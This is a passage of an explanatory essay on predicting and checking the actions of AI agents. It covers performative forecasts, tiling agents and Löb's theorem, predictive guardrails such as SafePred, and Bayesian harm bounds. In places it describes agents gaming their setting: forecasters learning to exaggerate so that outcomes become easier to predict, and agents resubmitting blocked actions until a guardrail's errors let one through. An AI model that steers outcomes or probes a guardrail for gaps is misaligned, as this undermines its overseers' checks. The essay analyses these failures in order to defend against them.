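A stable forecast doesn't always have the smallest error. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) distinguishes it from a performatively optimal forecast, which has the smallest error after people have reacted. If the agent's error for each directory in the first example is the squared difference between *f* and the result (1 if somebody needs the directory, 0 otherwise), the stable forecast of 13.3% has an average error of 0.116. A forecast of 22.5% lowers the share of directories that somebody needs to 8.75% and has an average error of 0.099. An agent rewarded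 for accuracy in use would therefore learn to exaggerate, because alarmed owners make the directories easier to predict.

Accuracy is also a poor goal if many different forecasts would come true. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate forecasts of social events are always possible, however the forecasts influence the events, but finds that they are often undesirable. For example, a forecast that a project will fail can come true because it leads the company to cancel the project.

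### Making forecasters compete

One way to avoid performative forecasts is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. This works if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the response, and if the list describes the responses in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about several restaurants without saying what she would order, so a forecaster can still influence her choice of dish. Forecasting each action separately also reintroduces the steering problem from the database example.

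Hudson's solution is to ask two or more forecasters and score each one by how much better it does than the others. With two forecasters, the score is

score of the first = s(first forecast) − s(second forecast)

and the second gets the same number with the opposite sign. Making the outcome easier to predict no longer helps, because it raises both terms. For each action, the company believes whichever forecast is more favorable.

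Suppose both forecasters claim that plan A has a 20% chance of finishing on time, when the true chance is 50%. The company chooses plan B, which they both forecast correctly, and each scores zero relative to the other. If one of them switches to 50% for plan A, the company chooses A. The honest forecaster's expected logarithmic score is then −0.69 and the other's is −0.92, so the honest forecaster gains 0.22 and the other loses 0.22. If one exaggerates the chances of plan B instead, the other can gain by forecasting B honestly.

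Hudson proves that the company then takes its best action whenever the forecasters are in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own forecasts. The company doesn't have to put numbers on its preferences or take terrible actions at random. But the proof assumes that the forecasters know the true probabilities. If both overlook the lawsuit, they will get equal scores, and neither has a reason to look for it. Forecasts for actions the company doesn't take can also be inaccurate, although Hudson shows that the company can reward accuracy about any action it is willing to take occasionally.

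In a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, Hudson trained models in a way that rewarded them for influencing the choice of action. With ordinary scoring, they became more accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate across all the actions, and the user's utility soon stopped rising. With competitive scoring, both accuracy and utility kept improving. Competitive scoring also reduced this influence in models that had already learned to exert it. Hudson describes the environment as a toy, and the results don't show how well the method would work with large language models.

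Competition can make decisions worse if one of the competitors also makes the decisions. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) considers a decision-maker and an adviser who each care only about being judged the better informed. An observer sees the results of the decisions but never those of the adviser's rejected proposals. If the two choose at the same time, a scoring test can identify which knows more. But with two options, no such test can also guarantee more than half of the value that the best decisions would bring, and tossing a coin already achieves half. If one chooses after hearing the other's choice, no scoring test can reliably identify the better informed. A company that lets one agent act, asks another for advice, and later keeps whichever has the better record is in much the same position as this observer, at least if the agents care more about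 being kept than about the results.

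## Predicting a more capable agent, or oneself

Sometimes the best way to do a job is to hand it to a more capable agent. The disk-space agent might pass on the clean-up, or the company might replace it with a better agent. A rollout of either action would have to include every command the more capable agent types, and a less capable forecaster can't guess those.

### The next move and the final result

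The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all its moves could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they couldn't have known its moves in advance, but they had good reason to expect it to beat most opponents. As a chess program gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* calls this Vingean uncertainty, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

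A forecaster's prediction that Deep Blue will win a chess game doesn't come from her predictions of its moves. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and she gives each a probability of 5%. A second program picks its moves at random using her probabilities. She has the same forecast of each program's next move, but she expects Deep Blue to win and the second program to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks bad, she should suspect that it is better than she thought, whereas the same move from the random program is probably bad. A rollout that samples a capable agent's actions from the forecaster's probabilities therefore makes the agent look incompetent.

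The principle concerns prediction without a machine's help. Someone with a fast computer and a copy of Deep Blue's program can predict its moves without being any good at chess. A reader of Arbital's page objects that one could also predict every move by working through the program's calculations on paper, which is true but would take far too long. The principle doesn't apply to games as simple as tic-tac-toe, where an ordinary person can already play perfectly.

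### When the aim is uncertain

Predicting that Deep Blue will win requires assuming that it is trying to win and is skilled enough to beat this opponent. Its programmers could be sure of its aim because they had written the procedure it used to search for moves. Developers train an agent built on a language model instead of writing its aim directly, so they have to judge from its behavior what it is trying to do.

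Suppose the more capable agent can find out who uses each directory. If its goal matches the company's, it is worth 9.7, the value we calculated earlier for an agent with free information. If its goal is only to free as much space as possible, it also deletes the backups, which is worth −100. An agent that fails to achieve its goal changes nothing, which is worth 0.

| Chance that the aim is right | Agent succeeds half the time | Agent always succeeds |
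|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 99% | 4.3 | 8.6 |

Greater skill makes the agent more valuable in the lower two rows but more harmful in the first. Compressing the directory is worth 6.4, so the company should give the job to the fully skilled agent only if it is at least 97% sure that the agent's aim is right. A record of successful work may not justify that confidence, because an agent with the wrong aim can also do well on servers that have no backups to delete.

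### Approving a successor without knowing its actions

In *Vingean reflection*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the title phrase for reasoning about an agent whose exact actions one can't foresee, especially an agent much like oneself. Such reasoning has to cover all the agent's possible actions at once, as in "whatever it deletes, it will first have checked that nobody needs it".

People who plan to think later trust their future selves to make decisions they haven't yet worked out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of someone who plans her route through an unfamiliar city but not her individual steps, because she trusts herself to figure those out on the way.

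In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to make such arguments mathematically exact. Their agents take an action only after proving that it is safe, meaning that it either achieves the goal or changes nothing important. Building a successor is also an action, so it requires the same proof. A design "tiles" if an agent with that design can approve a successor with the same design, which can approve another, and so on.

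Suppose an agent (the parent) and its successor use the same axioms and rules of proof. The parent can read the successor's program and prove that the successor will never delete a directory without first proving the deletion safe. To conclude that the deletions will be safe, the parent must also prove that whatever the successor proves is true. It can't prove this, even though it relies on the same axioms itself.

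The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Under this theorem, a proof system that can handle ordinary arithmetic can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" only when it can also prove *P* itself. The parent can therefore trust the successor's proof that a particular deletion is safe only if the parent could prove that too. If the parent doesn't know which deletions will come up, it would have to trust the successor's proofs in general, which it can't do.

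Adding the missing step as an extra axiom makes things worse, because the system can then prove anything. Let *P* be the false statement "deleting any directory is safe". The system can construct a sentence *L* that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then *P*". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose *L* is provable. The system can check proofs, so it can also prove that *L* is provable. Combining this with *L* gives a proof of *P*.
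2. By the extra axiom, whatever is provable is true, so *P* is true.
3. The system has now shown that if *L* is provable, then *P* is true. But that is exactly what *L* states, so the system has proved *L*.
4. *L* is therefore provable, and *P* follows.

### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest way around Löb's theorem is for each agent to build a successor with a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can show that a weaker one is reliable. But each generation can then prove less than the one before, and the chain must end after finitely many successors.

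Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid this decline. In the first, each agent in an endless chain trusts the next one's proofs provided that a certain number does not encode a contradiction in set theory. The agent can check this for any particular number but can't prove it for all of them, which blocks the argument that leads to disaster. But the agent can also prove that the condition fails for some number, so it believes that standard set theory contradicts itself, which hardly any mathematician believes.

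The other method uses a number *k* about which the agent knows nothing. If *k* is above zero, the agent may trust a successor's proofs after lowering *k* by one. From outside, we can make *k* large enough for a chain of successors of any length, but it isn't clear what *k* could mean to the agent.

Agents that trust their successors without any such argument have a different problem, called the procrastination paradox. An agent that must eventually press a button can leave the task to its successor, which can leave it to the next, and so on, so that no agent ever presses it.

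*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that some proof-based agents can approve successors similar to themselves if their environment is a network of causes with a particular structure. Demski and Garrabrant note that the results up to 2019 covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any outcome above a threshold instead of looking for the best one.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which is about proof, doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport use this in *Understanding Trust* (2025) to study agents that maximize expected utility. Their agent can alter itself to fix in advance how it will respond to some later situation. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never strictly prefers to do so. The agent only has to know that it will choose by the same rule later, not what it will choose.

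The assumptions are strong, however. Each alteration can change only one response. The environment must not reward or punish the alteration itself, and the agent's choices must not need coordinating with each other. The agent must also value its best later action at least as highly as it would if it already knew which action that was. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that the assumption comes close to violating the principle that one can't foresee a successor's actions. They call their results mathematical sketches.

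*Seeking Collaborators*, an appeal for more researchers to work on tiling, reports that the tiling requirement rules out most existing decision theories, but that the work is still far from giving "non-obvious" advice. Even a complete theory would show only that an agent keeps its design. A design that tiles will also preserve the original agent's aim if that aim is wrong.

### What past behavior reveals

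An observer without a proof about an agent's design has to rely mainly on what the agent has done. Richens and colleagues' theorem, discussed earlier, shows that a competent agent's choices reveal its model of an environment it already handles well. Bellot, Richens and Everitt ask in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) how far such choices can predict what the agent will do in a new environment.

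The analysis assumes that the agent acts as if it had a causal model and chose the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. It also assumes that the agent's beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it, and that the observer has seen the results of every decision there and can measure the utility the agent is maximizing.

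In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. It now has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a particular level. In the records, 40% of patients had that blood pressure without the drug. B worked for all of them and A worked for half, so this group contributes 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 in favor of B.

The other 60% had a different blood pressure, and the records don't show how well either treatment would work if a drug changed it. The AI might believe that only A would work for these patients, or that only B would. In its view, the advantage of B over A is therefore somewhere in the range

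0.2 − 0.6 ≤ advantage of B ≤ 0.2 + 0.6

or from −0.4 to 0.8. With no records, the range would be −1 to 1, so the records rule out 40% of it, but they don't settle which treatment the AI will choose.

If 90% of the patients had had that blood pressure, and the treatments had worked equally well for them, the range would be 0.35 to 0.55, and the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B. If half or fewer had it, the observer couldn't be sure of the AI's choice, whatever the results. A company that has seen an agent work only on servers with backups is in the worst position, because it can't rule out any choice on a server without backups from its records alone.

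Weaker assumptions widen the range:

| What the observer assumes about the AI | Range for the advantage of B |
|---|---|
| Its beliefs about the recorded environment are exactly right | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Those beliefs may misplace up to 10% of the probability | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| It has its own measure of health, which counts at least 90% of the recorded successes as successes | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| The causes of blood pressure have changed in some unknown way | −1 to 1 |

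These ranges allow for every causal model that fits the records, however contrived. They show what an observer can prove from the records. She may reasonably expect a capable medical AI to have a more sensible model than the worst one allowed, but she has to base that expectation on something else, such as knowledge of how the AI works or tests in more environments. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding environments where the AI's beliefs are correct can narrow the range.

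### Reading the plan or running a copy

An observer with access to the agent's program can also inspect the calculations behind its current choice or run a copy of it in a simulation. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Chung, Niekum and Krueger compared the two methods in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained four kinds of agent and tried to predict each agent's next five actions, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right.

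MuZero and an agent called Thinker plan by searching a model of the puzzle, so a predictor can read their plans. A predictor that saw only MuZero's current situation and action was right 40% of the time, compared with 87% when it also saw the line of play that MuZero had examined most often. Reading internal activity helped less for the two agents that did not search explicitly. Running copies of those agents in a learned simulator worked better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the simulator was almost perfect.

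Chung and colleagues then made the learned models worse, for example by shrinking them or making the puzzle partly random. Action predictions generally lost less accuracy with plan-reading than with simulation. A planner can still follow its plan when its model is somewhat wrong, but a copy in a bad simulator encounters situations that the agent never saw in training and may behave strangely. When the task was to predict whether the agent would step on a marked square, neither method was consistently more robust.

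These were small agents in one puzzle, and MuZero's plans are readable because its developers built an explicit search into it. A language model agent's written plan is even easier to read, but the agent's design doesn't guarantee that it will follow the plan. Simulating a copy of the agent avoids this problem but has the same difficulties with long horizons as any rollout.

### An agent inside its own model

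An agent that forecasts what will happen on a server also has to forecast its own later actions there. A complete model of the server would include the agent, and therefore the model itself. The model would have to be as large as the agent, leaving no room for anything else. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, an agent can't fit inside its own head. So it has to describe itself in outline, as it would any other system too large to model in full.

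Even a model of unlimited size can fail if the agent it predicts reacts to the prediction. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will look at the map and deliberately build the road somewhere else. No map can be right, however much paper the mapmaker has. In the same way, an agent that always does the opposite of its own forecast can't predict itself accurately.

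A forecast of one's own choice can also interfere with making it. Suppose the disk-space agent becomes certain that it will compress the directory. If it tries to work out the value of deleting by asking what usually follows when it deletes, it needs

P(harm | delete) = P(harm and delete) / P(delete) = 0/0

which is undefined. The forecast for the action it won't take has disappeared, although that is what the agent needs for the comparison.

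### The five-and-ten problem

Reasoning by logical proof handles impossible cases without dividing by zero, but it can lead to worse errors. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own program and searches for a proof of what each choice would earn. It takes the five if it finds a proof that doing so earns more, and otherwise it takes the ten.

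With enough time to search, the agent always takes the five, though one would expect it to take the ten. Suppose the statement "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0" is provable. The agent then finds the proof and takes the five, so it gets 5 and the first half is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. So if the statement is provable, it is true. The agent's proof system can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement itself, and the agent finds that proof and takes the five.

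More thought doesn't help, because the proof is valid. Making the agent slightly unsure of its action doesn't always help either. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly, but only because it assumes it would be malfunctioning.

The agent could instead try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, and learn from the results. This works in many cases, but an action can have different effects when it is a rare exception than when it is a habit. Suppose a woman applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might not affect her chances, but the interviewer would reject her if she were generally willing to steal.

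Demski and Garrabrant use the choice between two banknotes to show that nobody has a good general account of "what if I did otherwise", even when everything else about the situation is known. They don't expect intelligent machines to fail at this choice. The problem doesn't arise for most working agents because their designers have separated the agent from its environment. The predictive model takes an action as an input, much like Pearl's "do", without estimating how likely the agent is to choose it. This works well unless something in the environment predicts the agent or runs the same program.

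### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

The agent in the five-and-ten problem knows its own program, so in principle its choice follows from what it knows. Ordinary probability theory assigns a probability of 1 to everything that follows from what one knows, so it can't represent logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a calculation one hasn't finished. For example, the disk-space agent may know the billing program and all its data and still not know how tonight's run will end.

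The usual argument for the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Someone who hasn't finished their calculations can't be safe from every such set, because a bookmaker who has calculated further knows more. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed in 2016, requires protection only against bookmakers who have to work quickly.

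"Logical Induction" treats a statement's probability as the market price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The traders are computer programs, and the market sets its prices so that no trader that runs quickly enough can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose the agent has an endless series of slow simulations to run. In 90% of them the billing run succeeds, and no quick test can identify which ones. If the market kept charging 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 when a given simulation succeeds, a trader could buy every ticket and gain an average of 30 cents on each. The price must therefore approach 90 cents, even for simulations that haven't finished. If a quick test can identify some of the failures, another trader can profit from it until prices reflect its results.

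This guarantee applies to the long run. Demski and colleagues point out that the early prices can be almost anything, because the system hasn't had time to compute better ones. The system also still has no direct probability for its own complete state of belief, because a statement listing all its current probabilities is always far longer than any statement it has priced.

### Copies that make the same choice

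*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else they will observe. Each hypothesis an agent considers describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so the agent can learn about others from its own choices. This matters for AI because developers often run many copies of one model.

Suppose two copies of the disk-space agent look after two servers that hold the same archive. Deleting the archive from one server is worth 10 if the other server keeps it, and −100 if both copies delete it. Asking the owner is worth 4. Based on past records, the chance that the other server's archive will be deleted is 5%. An agent that treats this figure as independent of its own choice values deletion at 4.5, so it deletes. Its copy reasons the same way, so both servers lose the archive. An agent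 that recognizes the similarity expects its copy to delete the archive if it does, so it asks the owner.

Philosophers call the first way of reasoning causal decision theory and the second evidential decision theory. The engineers' log in the previous section seemed to support the first, but the two cases differ. The engineers' deletions were linked to safety through a check that the agent skips, so the link doesn't hold for the agent's own deletions. The two copies' decisions remain linked whatever they decide, because both copies run the same program.

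Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents' predictions come to match reality if the true universe is among the hypotheses the agents start with. This condition is hard to meet when agents model one another, because each hypothesis must contain agents with hypotheses of their own. The researchers meet it with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that use the same device. When any definite answer would contradict itself, the device answers at random.

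The drawback is that the agents are idealized. Demski and Garrabrant had already noted that agents based on reflective oracles need unlimited computing power and know every consequence of their beliefs, so they have none of the logical uncertainty that real agents face. The agents also end up doing what is best given their beliefs about how similar they are, and those beliefs may be hard to test. If both copies always ask the owner, for example, neither finds out whether the other would have deleted the archive.

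## Checking predicted effects before an action is carried out

A company that doesn't want to rely on an agent's own judgment can put a second program, called a guardrail, between the agent and the server. The guardrail examines each command before it runs and can stop it. Most guardrails are reactive, meaning they check only whether a command looks dangerous in the present situation. A predictive guardrail forecasts what the command would lead to and checks whether that looks dangerous.

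*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake that a reactive guardrail would probably miss. An agent is setting up a project that needs a different version of the programming language Python, so it changes the version the whole computer uses. The project now runs, but other services that depended on the old version break, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system.

### From forecast to verdict

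SafePred is a predictive guardrail for agents that operate a computer. It works in four steps:

1. The agent proposes one or more actions.
2. A language model receives each action along with the current screen, the task, the agent's plan and recent steps, and a list of safety rules. It describes how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example by creating an obstacle that nobody can remove.
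3. The same model lists the rules that these effects would break and explains why. A fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.
4. If at least one action scores no higher than a set limit, the agent carries out one of those. Otherwise it gets the forecast and the explanation back, revises its plan and proposes again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

The model might forecast that deleting the directory will free disk space and that the month-end billing run may fail. It predicts the billing failure directly, without a rollout of the steps leading up to it. This avoids feeding errors back into the model, but a person then has no sequence of predicted events to check.

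Chen and colleagues tested the SafePred guardrail on an agent built on GPT-4o. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the safety rules from 87% to 99%, and the share it completed from 22% to 35%. With HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail, the agent followed the rules in 93% of tasks and completed 24%. On WASP, where attackers have planted instructions in web pages, SafePred raised compliance from 55% to 98%.

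There is weaker evidence that looking further ahead caused these gains. The reported percentages imply that 44 of the desktop tasks carried delayed risks. The agent followed the rules in 41 of them both with no guardrail and with HarmonyGuard, and in all 44 with SafePred. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35%, but its other figures imply 25%, or one more task than the agent completed with no guardrail. When the guardrails only had to label recorded steps from WASP as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. Much of SafePred's advantage may therefore come from the advice it gives after blocking an action.

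### Advice, vetoes and their price

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of this kind of guardrail help. They ran each agent in three ways: without outside forecasts, with a forecasting model it could consult but did not have to follow, and with a guardrail that checked its proposed actions and blocked those with a high predicted risk. The same language model normally served as both agent and forecaster.

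They used two test environments. HarnessAudit consists of digital office work, such as filing a compliance report, with rules about which tools, files and information the agent may use. IS-Bench consists of simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan. The table compares results without forecasts to results with blocking. HarnessAudit scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the percentage of IS-Bench tasks that the agent completed while passing the safety checks.

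| Agent | Digital safety | Digital completion | Safe household success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

Blocking made all four agents safer on digital tasks, but three of them completed fewer of those tasks. On household tasks, it clearly helped only Gemini and clearly hurt GLM. The other two changed by about a point, which could easily be chance. Blocking also used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes) on digital tasks and about three times as many on household tasks.

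Optional forecasts had less effect, changing the digital safety score by between −3.4 and +2.6 points. Agents consulted the forecaster in 25% to 47% of digital tasks, and in household tasks the rate ranged from zero for GPT-5.6-Terra to 16% for Gemini. After consulting it in digital tasks, agents usually changed their next action, but the recorded rate of changing an unsafe action to a safe one never exceeded 20%.

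Zhao and colleagues also tested forecasts separately from agents, using recordings of earlier runs. Seven models had to predict whether a given later action would break a rule, up to six actions ahead in digital work and three in household tasks. Many had high accuracy but low recall (the share of real risks that a forecaster catches). For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action, though not all of them got steadily worse. Forecasting six actions ahead is difficult partly because the forecaster also has to guess what the agent will do in the meantime.

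The disk-space example shows why accuracy is the wrong measure here. Suppose the agent deletes a directory unless the guardrail raises an alarm, in which case it asks the owner. Let *r* be the guardrail's recall, and let *f* be the share of unused directories for which it raises a false alarm. With the utilities from the original table,

value = 4.5 + 5.2r − 5.7f

A guardrail that catches 20% of the needed directories and raises false alarms for 2% of the unused ones is right 94% of the time. With it, the agent averages 5.4, which is worse than the 6.4 it averages when it compresses everything without a guardrail. A guardrail that catches 80% of the needed directories and raises false alarms for 10% of the unused ones is right only about 90% of the time, but the agent averages 8.1 with it.

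### Do the forecasts do the work?

Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents respond to the content of a forecast by replacing each explanation with unrelated text about the workspace. With the Qwen agent, digital safety rose from 85.1 to 88.6, and completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Qwen's safety score therefore didn't depend on a meaningful explanation, but the forecasts may still have been useful, because the guardrail still used its real verdict on whether to block. With Gemini, unrelated text lowered both scores.

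They then reversed the verdicts as well. The safety score rose to 90.1, the highest of any version, while completion fell to 13.7. A reversed guardrail blocks whatever it considers harmless, which is most of what an agent proposes, so the agent breaks few rules because it does very little. For Gemini, reversal produced a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7. A safety score therefore can't show that foresight works without a completion score alongside it.

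In another version, the guardrail ran each action in a separate copy of the environment and judged the real result. This raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4, but Qwen's and GLM's scores were slightly lower than with ordinary forecasts. Violations can still occur later in the task even when the guardrail judges one action correctly.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, also gave agents perfect forecasts, by letting them try any action in an exact copy of the environment before carrying it out. The researchers tested nine models that can process images on four kinds of task, including a box-pushing puzzle and control of a robot arm. With the copy available, average success fell for six of the models and rose by only one or two percentage points for two others. It fell further when the agents had to simulate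 before acting.

GPT-5 used the simulation in only 21% of tasks, and the smallest Qwen model in only 7%. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly every task, but its success rate dropped from 35% to 27%. Qian and colleagues found that some agents kept replanning without making progress, misread the simulated results, or lost track of the task. Agents that simulated more often tended to fail more often, although they may have simulated more when a task was hard.

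Agents also tended to use simulation to confirm a single guess. Qian and colleagues recommend proposing several possibilities, simulating each and comparing the results, as in a decision table. The newer agents that Zhao and colleagues tested also tended to confirm a single guess. One of them prepared a compliance report, received a forecast of zero risk, and filed the report unchanged. The evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

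### A bound on the chance of harm

SafePred relies on one model's forecast, with no guarantee that the forecast is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, instead keep many hypotheses about the world and let any sufficiently plausible one block an action. Suppose the agent has three hypotheses about old directories, with invented numbers:

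| Hypothesis | Current probability | Chance that deleting does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all are abandoned | 0.90 | 1% |
| Billing uses a few | 0.08 | 5% |
| Billing uses most | 0.02 | 60% |

The average chance of harm is 2.5%. If the company accepts up to 10%, a guardrail that uses the average allows the deletion, even though one hypothesis implies that it is very dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues rank the hypotheses by their current probability and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it, where α is a number between 0 and 1. The guardrail then uses the highest chance of harm under any remaining hypothesis. With α = 0.05, the third hypothesis is excluded because its probability, 0.02, is less than 0.05 × 1. The highest remaining chance of harm is 5%, so the guardrail allows the deletion. With α = 0.01,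 the third hypothesis stays and the guardrail blocks the deletion.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment,

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm among the hypotheses kept

provided that α is less than δ times the probability that the true hypothesis had at the start. The proof rests on how far bad luck can push the true hypothesis down. The chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. As long as it stays above that level, it is among the hypotheses kept, so the highest figure can't be lower than the true one. This holds even if the agent's own actions change the data it sees.

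The guarantee fails if the true hypothesis isn't on the list, which is the realizability problem again. A longer list makes that less likely but also makes the guarantee less useful. With a million equally probable hypotheses and δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.00000005, so a hypothesis with a probability of one in ten million can block an action.

In a simulation, an agent chose among ten levers up to 25 times, and the episode ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a limit. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent had few explosions and earned little. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average chance of harm. But the agent had 1,024 equally probable hypotheses, so the guarantee provides no assurance once α reaches 1/1,024, as it did at those intermediate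 values.

Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk. If an agent takes 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93%.

Bengio and colleagues list further open problems. Nobody can yet compute the required probabilities for a realistic set of hypotheses. A neural network could estimate them, but the agent might learn to find actions whose harm the network underestimates.

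### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of designs that includes this bound. In a guaranteed safe system, a world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The verifier may produce a full proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation.

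They argue for this approach because testing can't cover every situation. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridge building in the 1870s, before engineers had better theory, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within a decade.

Critics reply that proving something about a model doesn't prove it about the world. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the design only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality, and he would rather study the threats directly. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, urges extreme skepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. One of his examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software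 would run as designed, but no guarantee that the landing would succeed.

A check can fail because its model of the surroundings is wrong, even if everything else works. Suppose a team tests an agent's hacking skills on machines set up for the purpose, but misconfigures the test so that the agent can also reach real organizations' computers. A guardrail built on the team's assumption that whatever the agent attacks is part of the test could correctly predict what every command would do and still allow a real attack, because the rules permit attacks on test machines and it would treat the target as one.

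*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, answers several objections. The world model need not be exact as long as its claims are true. It can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature, much as an agent can work with a range of 2% to 10% for billing's needs. A monitor can compare incoming data with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler, more cautious program when the two differ. Every other approach to safety also depends on assumptions about the world, but this one at least makes them explicit.

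These replies are strongest for factors that someone thought to include. A model can be safely imprecise about a temperature only if it includes that temperature, and a monitor can detect unexpected results only in what it measures. The monitor may also detect a problem too late, since the directory is already gone by the time the billing run fails.

The reply also describes a less demanding check that handles this last problem better. The verifier proves only that, after the next few steps, the cautious program could still bring the system back to safety, not that the capable program will always act safely. This proof covers a short horizon, but the verifier has to repeat it as the system runs.

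The approach has lost some institutional backing for a full demonstration. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led. ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it would stop investing in specialized AI systems that use its mathematical tools and would expand the tools instead, because general AI systems had advanced so quickly. It cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop a general-purpose workflow, according to *Safeguarded AI*. In 2026 ARIA also decided to focus the programme's applications mainly on cybersecurity.

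The change moves the programme toward software, where even the critics accept that proofs can be useful, and away from showing that the method works across the wider world. This shift isn't evidence that guaranteed safe AI can't work.

### When to ask a person

SafePred sends blocked actions back to the agent. The agent then searches for an action the guardrail will accept, and like any other search, this can exploit the guardrail's errors. If each harmful script has an independent 20% chance of getting past the guardrail, and the agent proposes five of them in turn, the chance that at least one gets through is 67%.

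In one of Zhao and colleagues' household cases, in rough outline, an agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the pour and advised switching the strip off, but the simulator didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecaster put the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, although its output mentioned that the strip was still live. The agent poured the water and failed both the safety check and the task.

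Pouring was no safer at the second proposal than at the first, so this was a good time to ask a person. SafePred's published procedure limits the number of attempts but doesn't specify what happens when they run out. It would be natural to add a step that hands the decision to a person at that point. For irreversible actions, the limit should probably be one or two attempts.

An agent should also ask the owner when the forecaster is known to be poor at the kind of case in question, whatever risk score it gives. The earlier formula gives the minimum recall the guardrail needs. If it raises false alarms for 10% of unused directories, deleting under its supervision is better than compressing only when its recall is above about 48%. A team can estimate recall from past jobs, but the estimate will be rough if the records contain few harmful deletions. In that case, the agent should compress or,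 if compressing might also do harm, ask the owner.

Asking the owner also has limits. With 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, the agent sends the owner a question in 13.5% of jobs, and 70% of those questions are false alarms. An owner who sees mostly false alarms may start approving deletions without looking. The owner also can't warn the agent of a court order that only the lawyers know about.

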